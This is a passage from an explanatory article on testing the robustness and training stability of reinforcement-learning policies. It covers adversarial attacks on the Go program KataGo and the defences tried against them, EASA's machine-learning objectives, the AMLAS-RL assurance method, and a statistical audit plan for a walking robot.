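The car's failure rate is so close to the limit that chance could explain why the car passed with action noise but failed without it, since the standard error is about 0.2 percentage points. In the figures GS and colleagues report, this policy passed every test with delays of two or five steps and failed every test without a delay, although they describe it as unreliable under delay. The delay did reduce the average return from 23.4 to 18.6.

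The result also depends heavily on the safety budget. The algorithm was trained to keep the average cost below 25, but the test allowed 100 per episode. In the grid where an attacker chose small errors for the car's sensors and actions, the average upper bound was 5.2% with a budget of 100 and 46% with a budget of 25.

GS and colleagues also use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate a lower bound on the average return. This requires no assumption about the distribution of returns except their lowest and highest possible values. When that range is wide, the bound can be too low to be useful. On a task where a small robot had to reach a goal, the average return was 21.7 and the lower bound was −278, which implies an assumed range of about 20,000.

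The guarantee on failure rates assumes that the episodes are independent and that the policy does not change. It applies only to the simulator and the tested settings, not to settings between them. GS and colleagues trained only one policy per algorithm for each robot, so the results don't show how the algorithms rank.

### Opponents that look for weaknesses

Robustness to other agents is harder to test than robustness to physical changes such as a slippery floor, because other agents can adapt to the policy. An opponent, for example, can learn to exploit the policy's weaknesses.

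In 2020, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained such opponents for simulated humanoids that had learned their games by playing against copies of themselves (self-play). The humanoids performed below human level, so they may have lost because they lacked skill.

A stronger test used KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo, with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary won more than 97% of games, even when KataGo searched enough to be superhuman. It still lost to amateurs, because it had learned to exploit KataGo but not to play Go well in general.

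The winning strategy leads KataGo to form a ring of stones. KataGo underestimates how vulnerable the ring is until the adversary captures it. Human experts learned to use this cyclic attack against several superhuman programs. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers manually patched a separate exploit based on passing, but found the cyclic attack much harder to remove.

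### Attempts to repair the Go programs

KataGo's developers began adding cyclic positions to its training in December 2022. By May 2023, its network beat the original adversary in 94.1% of games without any search. But a retrained version of the adversary still won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. (Visits measure the amount of search, and about 64 are enough for superhuman play.)

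Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences against new adversaries. The first was KataGo's own training on cyclic positions. The second was nine rounds of training in which an adversary learned to beat the program and the program then learned to beat that adversary. The third was a new program trained with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, to test whether KataGo's convolutional network caused the vulnerability.

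| Defence | New attack | Visits used by the defender | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic positions, December 2023 network | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Cyclic positions, December 2023 network | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Cyclic positions, May 2024 network | Larger cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Last adversary of the race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine-round arms race | Separately trained cyclic | 512 | 81% |
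| Nine-round arms race | Separately trained cyclic | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, and a rule against repeating a board position then prevents KataGo from recapturing. The attack took 6% as much computation as training the network it defeated.

The defences did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, an account by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the first attack in the table won only 27% of games when the defender used 65,536 visits. The attack that won 81% of games after the arms race was nearly useless when the defender searched more.

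All three defended programs still lost to some opponent trained with little computation. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against a fixed attack takes much less computation than finding it. In their arms race, the attacks took 18 times as much as the defences. Each program beat the adversaries it had trained against but lost to the next one, even though people saw only slight differences in the new rings and found them no harder to handle. The vision transformer also lost, so the convolutional network is unlikely to be the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that only plays copies of itself may never see the positions that would expose its mistake.

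These attackers had unusual access, because they could query the program's network as often as they liked while the program stayed frozen. A developer could restrict queries or keep updating the program. But restricting access after an attack becomes known wouldn't prevent people from using it, since human experts reproduced several of the attacks by hand.

A larger and more varied supply of attacks might help. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that looks for situations in which a multi-agent policy fails. It is faster than the methods used against KataGo because it doesn't train an adversary. Its quality-diversity search keeps the most damaging example of each kind instead of a single worst case, which could provide the variety that the arms race lacked. The final test would still be to train a new adversary against the repaired policy.

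### Changes outside the chosen set

One objection to robust training is that a policy's robustness to a chosen set of changes is weak evidence of its robustness to others. Two results support this. KataGo had trained on cyclic positions but lost to the gift attack, a different kind of attack. The TRPO-Lagrangian car's failure rate stayed between 4.6% and 5.3% when its mass and friction changed by up to 25%, but rose to 18.9% after a mild change of layout.

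RAPO is a partial counterexample, because its Walker2d policy still performed well at scales far outside the training range. Mass and torque vary continuously, so a robot slightly heavier than any in training faces almost the same problem. Developers can reasonably expect gradual changes of this kind to have gradual effects, though they still have to test where performance starts to decline. They have much less reason to expect this for new layouts or opponents, where a change that looks small to a person can make the policy fail.

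Protecting a policy against one change can also make it depend more on everything else staying the same. The robust robot takes the long path because its uncertainty set covers only the smooth floor. Suppose the long path runs beside the open stairwell, and the robot has a 7% chance of falling there, with a penalty of 100. The long path is then worth about −4.2 instead of 3. If the smooth floor is as safe as the simulator assumed, the ordinary policy still earns 4.5, and the robust policy does worse because its designers left out the risk of falling into the stairwell.

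If developers kept adding every imaginable change to the set that a policy must handle, the safest policy would eventually be to stand still. They can instead base the set on measured loads, worn motors and past accidents, and have the robot stop when conditions leave the tested range. This works for changes that the robot can measure, such as the weight of its load. KataGo had no such warning of the cyclic attack, because every move was legal and its own evaluation of the position was wrong.

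## How stability evidence enters a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Developers divide one main claim into smaller claims and support each with evidence such as test results, calculations or records of how they built the system. The makers of the walking robot might claim that it falls in at most 5% of its crossings of a tiled room, on floors with at least 80% of normal friction. To support this, they need test results for the policy, measurements showing that the simulated floor behaves like the real one, and a reason to believe that the robot stops if the floor is too slippery. A reviewer can then challenge each part separately.

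People who share a room with the robot encounter only the finished policy, so it isn't obvious that evidence about training convergence or variation between training runs belongs in the safety case.

### The frozen-policy argument

The argument for leaving them out goes like this:

1. The developer freezes the policy before release, so it no longer learns.
2. The developer can test that policy directly.
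3. The stability of the training therefore doesn't matter for safety.

Much of what is known about stability fits this argument. An erratic training run can produce a robust policy, one that converges can produce a robot that only crouches, and a replicable algorithm can train every robot to walk along the edge of the stairwell. Testing the policy itself avoids these complications, but the argument has weak points.

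The first premise is false if the robot keeps learning in use. Test results describe the policy that was tested, and every later update changes that policy slightly. The safety case would then need evidence about the learning itself, such as how often a single update ruins a good policy and how quickly the robot would detect this. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2018 proposal by Bragg and Habli for such adaptive systems, which relies on continuous monitoring and fail-safe transitions. The framework proposed by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) instead prevents adaptive or continuous learning in safety-related systems, according to the agency's statement quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*.

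Developers also retrain between releases. The safety argument still holds if they freeze each new policy and repeat all the tests on it. If they instead reuse the old results on the grounds that the algorithm and settings haven't changed, the argument fails, because it then assumes that training runs differ little, which only repeated runs can show.

A developer who keeps training and testing policies until one passes is more likely to accept a policy that doesn't meet the standard. If the test wrongly passes 5% of policies that barely miss the standard, 20 such policies have a 64% chance of producing at least one pass. Using fresh episodes for each policy doesn't solve this, because every attempt is another chance of a false pass. The developer has to limit the number of attempts in advance or make the test stricter, and the safety case has to list the failed attempts.

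Even with a single attempt, the meaning of a pass depends on the training. Suppose a test passes 95% of safe policies and 5% of unsafe ones:

| Training runs that give an unsafe policy | Chance that a policy is unsafe after passing |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 5% |
| 90% | 32% |

The test is the same in every row, but a pass is much weaker evidence of safety if most training runs produce unsafe policies. A larger test would reduce this effect because fewer unsafe policies would pass, though it would help least with policies just over the limit.

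The second premise doesn't hold for failures too rare for random testing to measure, such as one fall into the stairwell in ten million crossings. Repeating the training doesn't supply the missing evidence, because forty policies that each pass 1,000 episodes could all have the same rare fault, just as several superhuman Go programs were all vulnerable to the cyclic attack. The makers would have to rely on directed searches for failures, certified bounds, or a barrier around the stairwell.

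Repeated training runs can still help testers decide where to look for failures. If ten policies behave alike in daylight but differently in the dark, training did not determine what the robot should do in the dark, so the testers should try it there.

The argument does hold for a single policy if the developer chose it before the final test, won't retrain it, and uses it only in conditions like those tested. The acceptable failure rate must also be high enough to measure. For example, a robot arm behind a fence may be allowed to drop 1% of its parcels. If it handles 299 randomly chosen parcels without a drop, the developer has shown with 95% confidence that its drop rate is below 1%, whether or not its learning curve was smooth.

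### What EASA asks for

EASA doesn't accept tests of the finished model as sufficient. In Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning (2024), EASA lists objectives for systems that assist people (Level 1) and systems that work with them as a team (Level 2). The paper isn't binding, and the agency says it is not yet definitive guidance. These are its main objectives on stability:

| Objective | What the applicant must provide | Evidence that EASA anticipates |
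|---|---|---|
| LM-07-SL | Evidence that the training process is reproducible | Estimates of the model family's bias and variance, for example by resampling the data |
| LM-11 | An analysis of the stability of the learning algorithm | The effects of replaced data points, noise and labelling errors in the training data, and possibly of random initial weights, optimisation methods and tuning |
| LM-12 | Verification that the trained model is stable | Tests with small input errors, such as sensor noise, over the whole operating range, including edge cases |
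| LM-13 | Verification that the trained model is robust in adverse conditions | Tests with conditions such as snow or fog, inputs from outside the operating range, and adversarial inputs |
| IMP-09 and IMP-10 | The same two verifications for the version that will run in service | Similar tests, but without a separate set of adversarial inputs |

EASA uses "stability of the trained model" to mean robustness to small errors in the model's inputs. LM-11 combines two other meanings of stability, algorithmic stability as Bousquet and Elisseeff defined it, which covers replaced data points, and run-to-run variation, which covers random initial weights. EASA includes both because managing such disturbances helps to demonstrate that the learning process is repeatable.

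LM-11 is also vague because EASA names sources of variation but specifies no number of runs, measure of spread or limit. An applicant could present three training runs with similar scores as the analysis, although three runs would usually miss a failure that affects one run in ten.

These objectives would need some adaptation for reinforcement learning. A developer can resample a fixed set of labelled images, but a robot produces its own data, so the closest equivalent to resampling is a complete new training run.

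EASA considers formal methods promising for LM-13 but says that current ones seem limited to local evaluations, much like the certificates that cover a single decision rather than a whole episode. EASA also started a research project, MLEAP, to find practical ways of meeting its objectives, including methods for verifying robustness and stability. The project's test cases were speech recognition for air traffic control, drone collision avoidance, and visual inspection for maintenance, and its final report came out in May 2024.

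Once the model is trained and frozen, the developer removes the parts used only for training, converts the rest for the target computer, and may change the number format. EASA also wants evidence that none of these steps altered the model's properties, and an assessment of any differences between the training and target platforms. This precaution is sensible because, in the language-model experiments, two programs using the same weights gave different probabilities to the same tokens. Results from testing the frozen policy on the developer's computer may therefore not apply exactly to the robot.

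Formal rules for reinforcement learning will still take some time. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* bases the agency's rulemaking task on Issue 02. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the first rule proposal, NPA 2025-07, covers supervised and unsupervised learning, and that reinforcement learning will follow.

In June 2026 the agency published Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, with comments open until 12 August. EASA (2026) says it adds reinforcement learning and Level 3 systems, whose human users may be remote or absent during operation. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that, on 10 September, this was still the latest version and responses to the comments on the rule proposal were still to come.

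mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay on the opening chapters of Issue 03, explains that EASA accepts that nobody can verify every behaviour of a learning system. The agency wants developers to limit the uncertainty instead, by defining the conditions in which the system may operate. According to the essay, developers may also gather evidence from shadow operations, in which a system normally runs alongside the real one without controlling anything.

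Shadow operation is less informative for a reinforcement-learning policy than for an image classifier. Suppose a person steers the walking robot while the policy only proposes torques. If the proposed torques would make the robot lean slightly too far left at every step, the person's steering keeps it upright, so the policy never has to recover from its own errors. The record would show many small disagreements but not the fall those errors would have caused.

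### Where stability fits in AMLAS-RL

Imrie and colleagues offer AMLAS-RL, a method designed for reinforcement learning. It adapts AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems), which guides developers of supervised-learning components through six stages, each of which produces part of a safety argument and the evidence for it. AMLAS-RL adjusts these stages for an agent that generates its own data. If the agent doesn't meet a requirement, the team returns to an earlier stage.

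The table lists the main outputs of each stage. Its last column suggests where stability evidence belongs, which Imrie and colleagues mostly leave open.

| Stage | Main outputs | Stability evidence that belongs there |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety scoping | Safety requirements for the component | Whether anyone will retrain the policy, or let it learn in use |
| 2. Safety requirements | The same requirements in a form that engineers can implement | Acceptable failure rates, with the confidence required |
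| 3. Data management | A training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan | Convergence checks, number of runs, perturbation set |
| 4. Model learning | The trained model, a development log and internal test results | Learning curves and results of all runs, including failed ones |
| 5. Model verification | Results from an independent team | Worst-case tests, operating-range tests, certified bounds |
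| 6. Deployment | Integration tests and a log of erroneous behaviour | Differences between simulated and real performance |

Stage 3 of AMLAS-RL differs most from the original method because it produces three plans instead of the datasets needed for supervised learning. The developers write the training plan, which describes the simulator, how episodes end, and how they will track whether the agent is learning and has converged. They also write the internal test plan. An independent team writes the verification plan and withholds it during development so that the developers can't tune the policy to pass it.

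In stage 4 the developers may train several candidate models, even with different rewards, and send the one that does best in internal tests to stage 5, which creates the same selection problem as before. The independent tests in stage 5 test the chosen model afresh, but the safety case should still record how many candidates there were.

Imrie and colleagues demonstrate the method on a simulated delivery vehicle with wheels. It has to reach its goal in at least 60% of missions, collide with an obstacle in at most 10%, and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. The training plan set an initial 500 episodes, and the trained model gave these results:

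| Test | Missions | Reached the goal | Collided | Average time steps in unsafe zones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' internal test | 1,000 | 60.2% | 7.6% | 15.9 |
| Independent test, random starts | 500 | 60.8% | 5.4% | 15.5 |
| Independent test, starts near the obstacle | 250 | 57.6% | 7.6% | 23.5 |

The verification team also used 5,000 missions to build a simplified probabilistic model of the vehicle's behaviour and checked the requirements on that model. The results were similar to those from the test with random starts. A problem appeared only when the vehicle started near the obstacle, and Imrie and colleagues concluded that the team should return to stage 3.

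The example shows why an independent, targeted test is useful, but chance alone could explain both the pass and the failure on this requirement. With 602 successes in 1,000 missions, the 95% lower bound on the success rate is just under 58%, so the internal test did not establish that the true rate meets the required 60%. The 57.6% success rate near the obstacle is also consistent with a true rate of 60%, because 250 missions give a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

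The rule on unsafe zones limits the time a vehicle spends in them to 20 steps per mission, but the tests measure only the average across missions. A vehicle could average 15.5 steps and still break the rule on half of its missions, by spending 31 steps in unsafe zones on those missions and none on the rest.

The example reports no repeated training runs, so it can't show whether another run would do as well. A vehicle that passes by 0.2 percentage points could fail after a slightly worse training run. The second round of testing would also need new scenarios, because the developers now know that the first round started the vehicle near the obstacle. In Issue 02, EASA similarly warns that going back to improve a supervised-learning model may invalidate the test data, in which case the applicant needs a new independent set.

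### An audit plan for the walking robot

Suppose the walking robot's makers want to claim that the released policy falls in at most 5% of crossings under every condition in its permitted range. They also want to claim that at most 10% of training runs produce an unacceptable policy. Later policies still need testing, but the second claim makes a passing test result more convincing.

**What to fix in advance.** The makers finish tuning first, on seeds that they won't use again. They then write down the following before the audited runs begin:

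- the algorithm, settings, length of training and version of the simulator
- a list of seeds for the audited runs
- the rule for choosing a checkpoint, which here is the highest score on separate validation episodes
- the definition of a failed run, which here is one that crashes or diverges, or whose chosen policy falls in more than 50 of 1,000 fresh episodes under normal conditions
- the rule for choosing the policy to release
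- the perturbations, the size of each test and the pass criteria

An independent tester holds the details of the perturbation tests and doesn't share them with the developers.

If 29 training runs all succeed, the makers can claim with 95% confidence that at most 10% of runs fail. But an algorithm that fails in only 2% of runs has a 44% chance of at least one failure in 29. The makers therefore choose a plan with 46 runs and one permitted failure, which supports the same claim. An algorithm that fails in 2% of runs would pass this plan with a probability of 77%, while one that fails in 10% of runs would pass only about 5% of the time.

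They have to choose between the plans before they start. If they added 17 runs whenever the first 29 had exactly one failure, an algorithm with a 10% failure rate would have a 7% chance of passing, either after 29 runs or after 46.

Even ten runs provide some evidence. If none of them fails, the upper bound on the share of bad runs is 26%. A policy that passes the test in the earlier table then has at most a 1.8% chance of being unsafe, compared with 0.6% when the share of bad runs is 10%.

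For each run, the makers record the chosen checkpoint's score, the last checkpoint's score, the worst drawdown, and any value estimates outside the possible range of −100 to 100. For the whole set, they report all 46 scores, the 5th percentile, and the CVaR of the worst 10%. They also record how close each policy takes the robot to the stairwell, because this distance may differ between policies with equal scores.

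Only the number of failed runs has a pass limit. The makers use the other measures to find possible problems. For example, a large drawdown is a reason not to resume training from that checkpoint. If several of the policies pass close to the stairwell, the makers should consider changing the reward before they continue.

The makers pick the successful run whose policy keeps the robot farthest from the stairwell. To test robustness to perturbations, the tester then runs that policy at 12 settings, which cover every combination of two levels of friction (100% and 80%), two loads (none and the heaviest permitted) and three tilt-sensor errors (none, 2 degrees forward and 2 degrees back).

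Constant sensor errors may not be the worst ones, so the tester also trains five adversaries that can change the tilt reading by up to 2 degrees at every step. The tester then runs the policy against the strongest adversary in new episodes. In another test, the robot starts beside the stairwell. The last test uses the real robot in a harness.

**Pass criteria.** The policy gets one attempt and has to pass every test:

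| Test | Size | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated training | 46 runs | At most 1 failed run |
| Permitted range | 1,000 episodes at each of 12 settings | At most 38 falls at every setting |
| Strongest trained adversary | 1,000 episodes | At most 38 falls |
| Starts beside the stairwell | 3,000 episodes | No fall into the stairwell |
| Real crossings in a harness | 300 crossings | At most 8 falls |

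With 38 falls in 1,000 episodes, the 95% upper bound on the fall rate is just below 5%. The tester doesn't need a Bonferroni correction because the policy has to pass at all 12 settings. If any setting has a true fall rate above 5%, the chance of passing all 12 is below 5%. The correction is necessary when a tester keeps only the settings that passed.

A policy that falls in 2% of episodes at every setting will almost certainly pass all 12. One that falls in 3% has slightly less than an even chance of doing so, although it meets the requirement. The tester could reduce these false rejections by running more episodes.

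The stairwell test puts an upper bound of 0.1% on the rate of falls into the stairwell, but only for episodes that start beside it. The adversary test gives no bound that covers all possible sensor errors, so the makers should state the search's computing budget in the safety case so that a reviewer can judge how thorough the search was.

The real crossings are a check on the simulator. If the robot falls nine or more times in 300 real crossings, the upper bound on its fall rate is above 5%, however well it did in simulation. A robot with a real fall rate of 2% would fall eight times or fewer, and so pass, about 85% of the time.

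**What triggers a repeat.** The makers decide in advance which changes invalidate which results:

| Event | What the makers repeat |
|---|---|
| A new training run with the same configuration | All the tests of the policy, but not the 46 runs |
| A new reward, algorithm, network size, training simulator or sensor | Everything |
| A different processor, number format or control program | The tests of the policy, on the new version |
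| A floor, load or type of room outside the tested range | The tests of the policy under the new conditions, before anyone uses it there |
| A fall into the stairwell | Everything, after they withdraw the robot and find the cause |
| Six or more falls in a month with 100 crossings | The comparison of the simulator with the real robot |

The last trigger is based on the assumption that the robot fell in about 2% of the test episodes. If its real fall rate is also 2%, six or more falls in 100 crossings will occur by chance about once in five years. An alarm in the first few months would therefore suggest that the real floors differ from the simulated ones, or that the robot's parts have worn.
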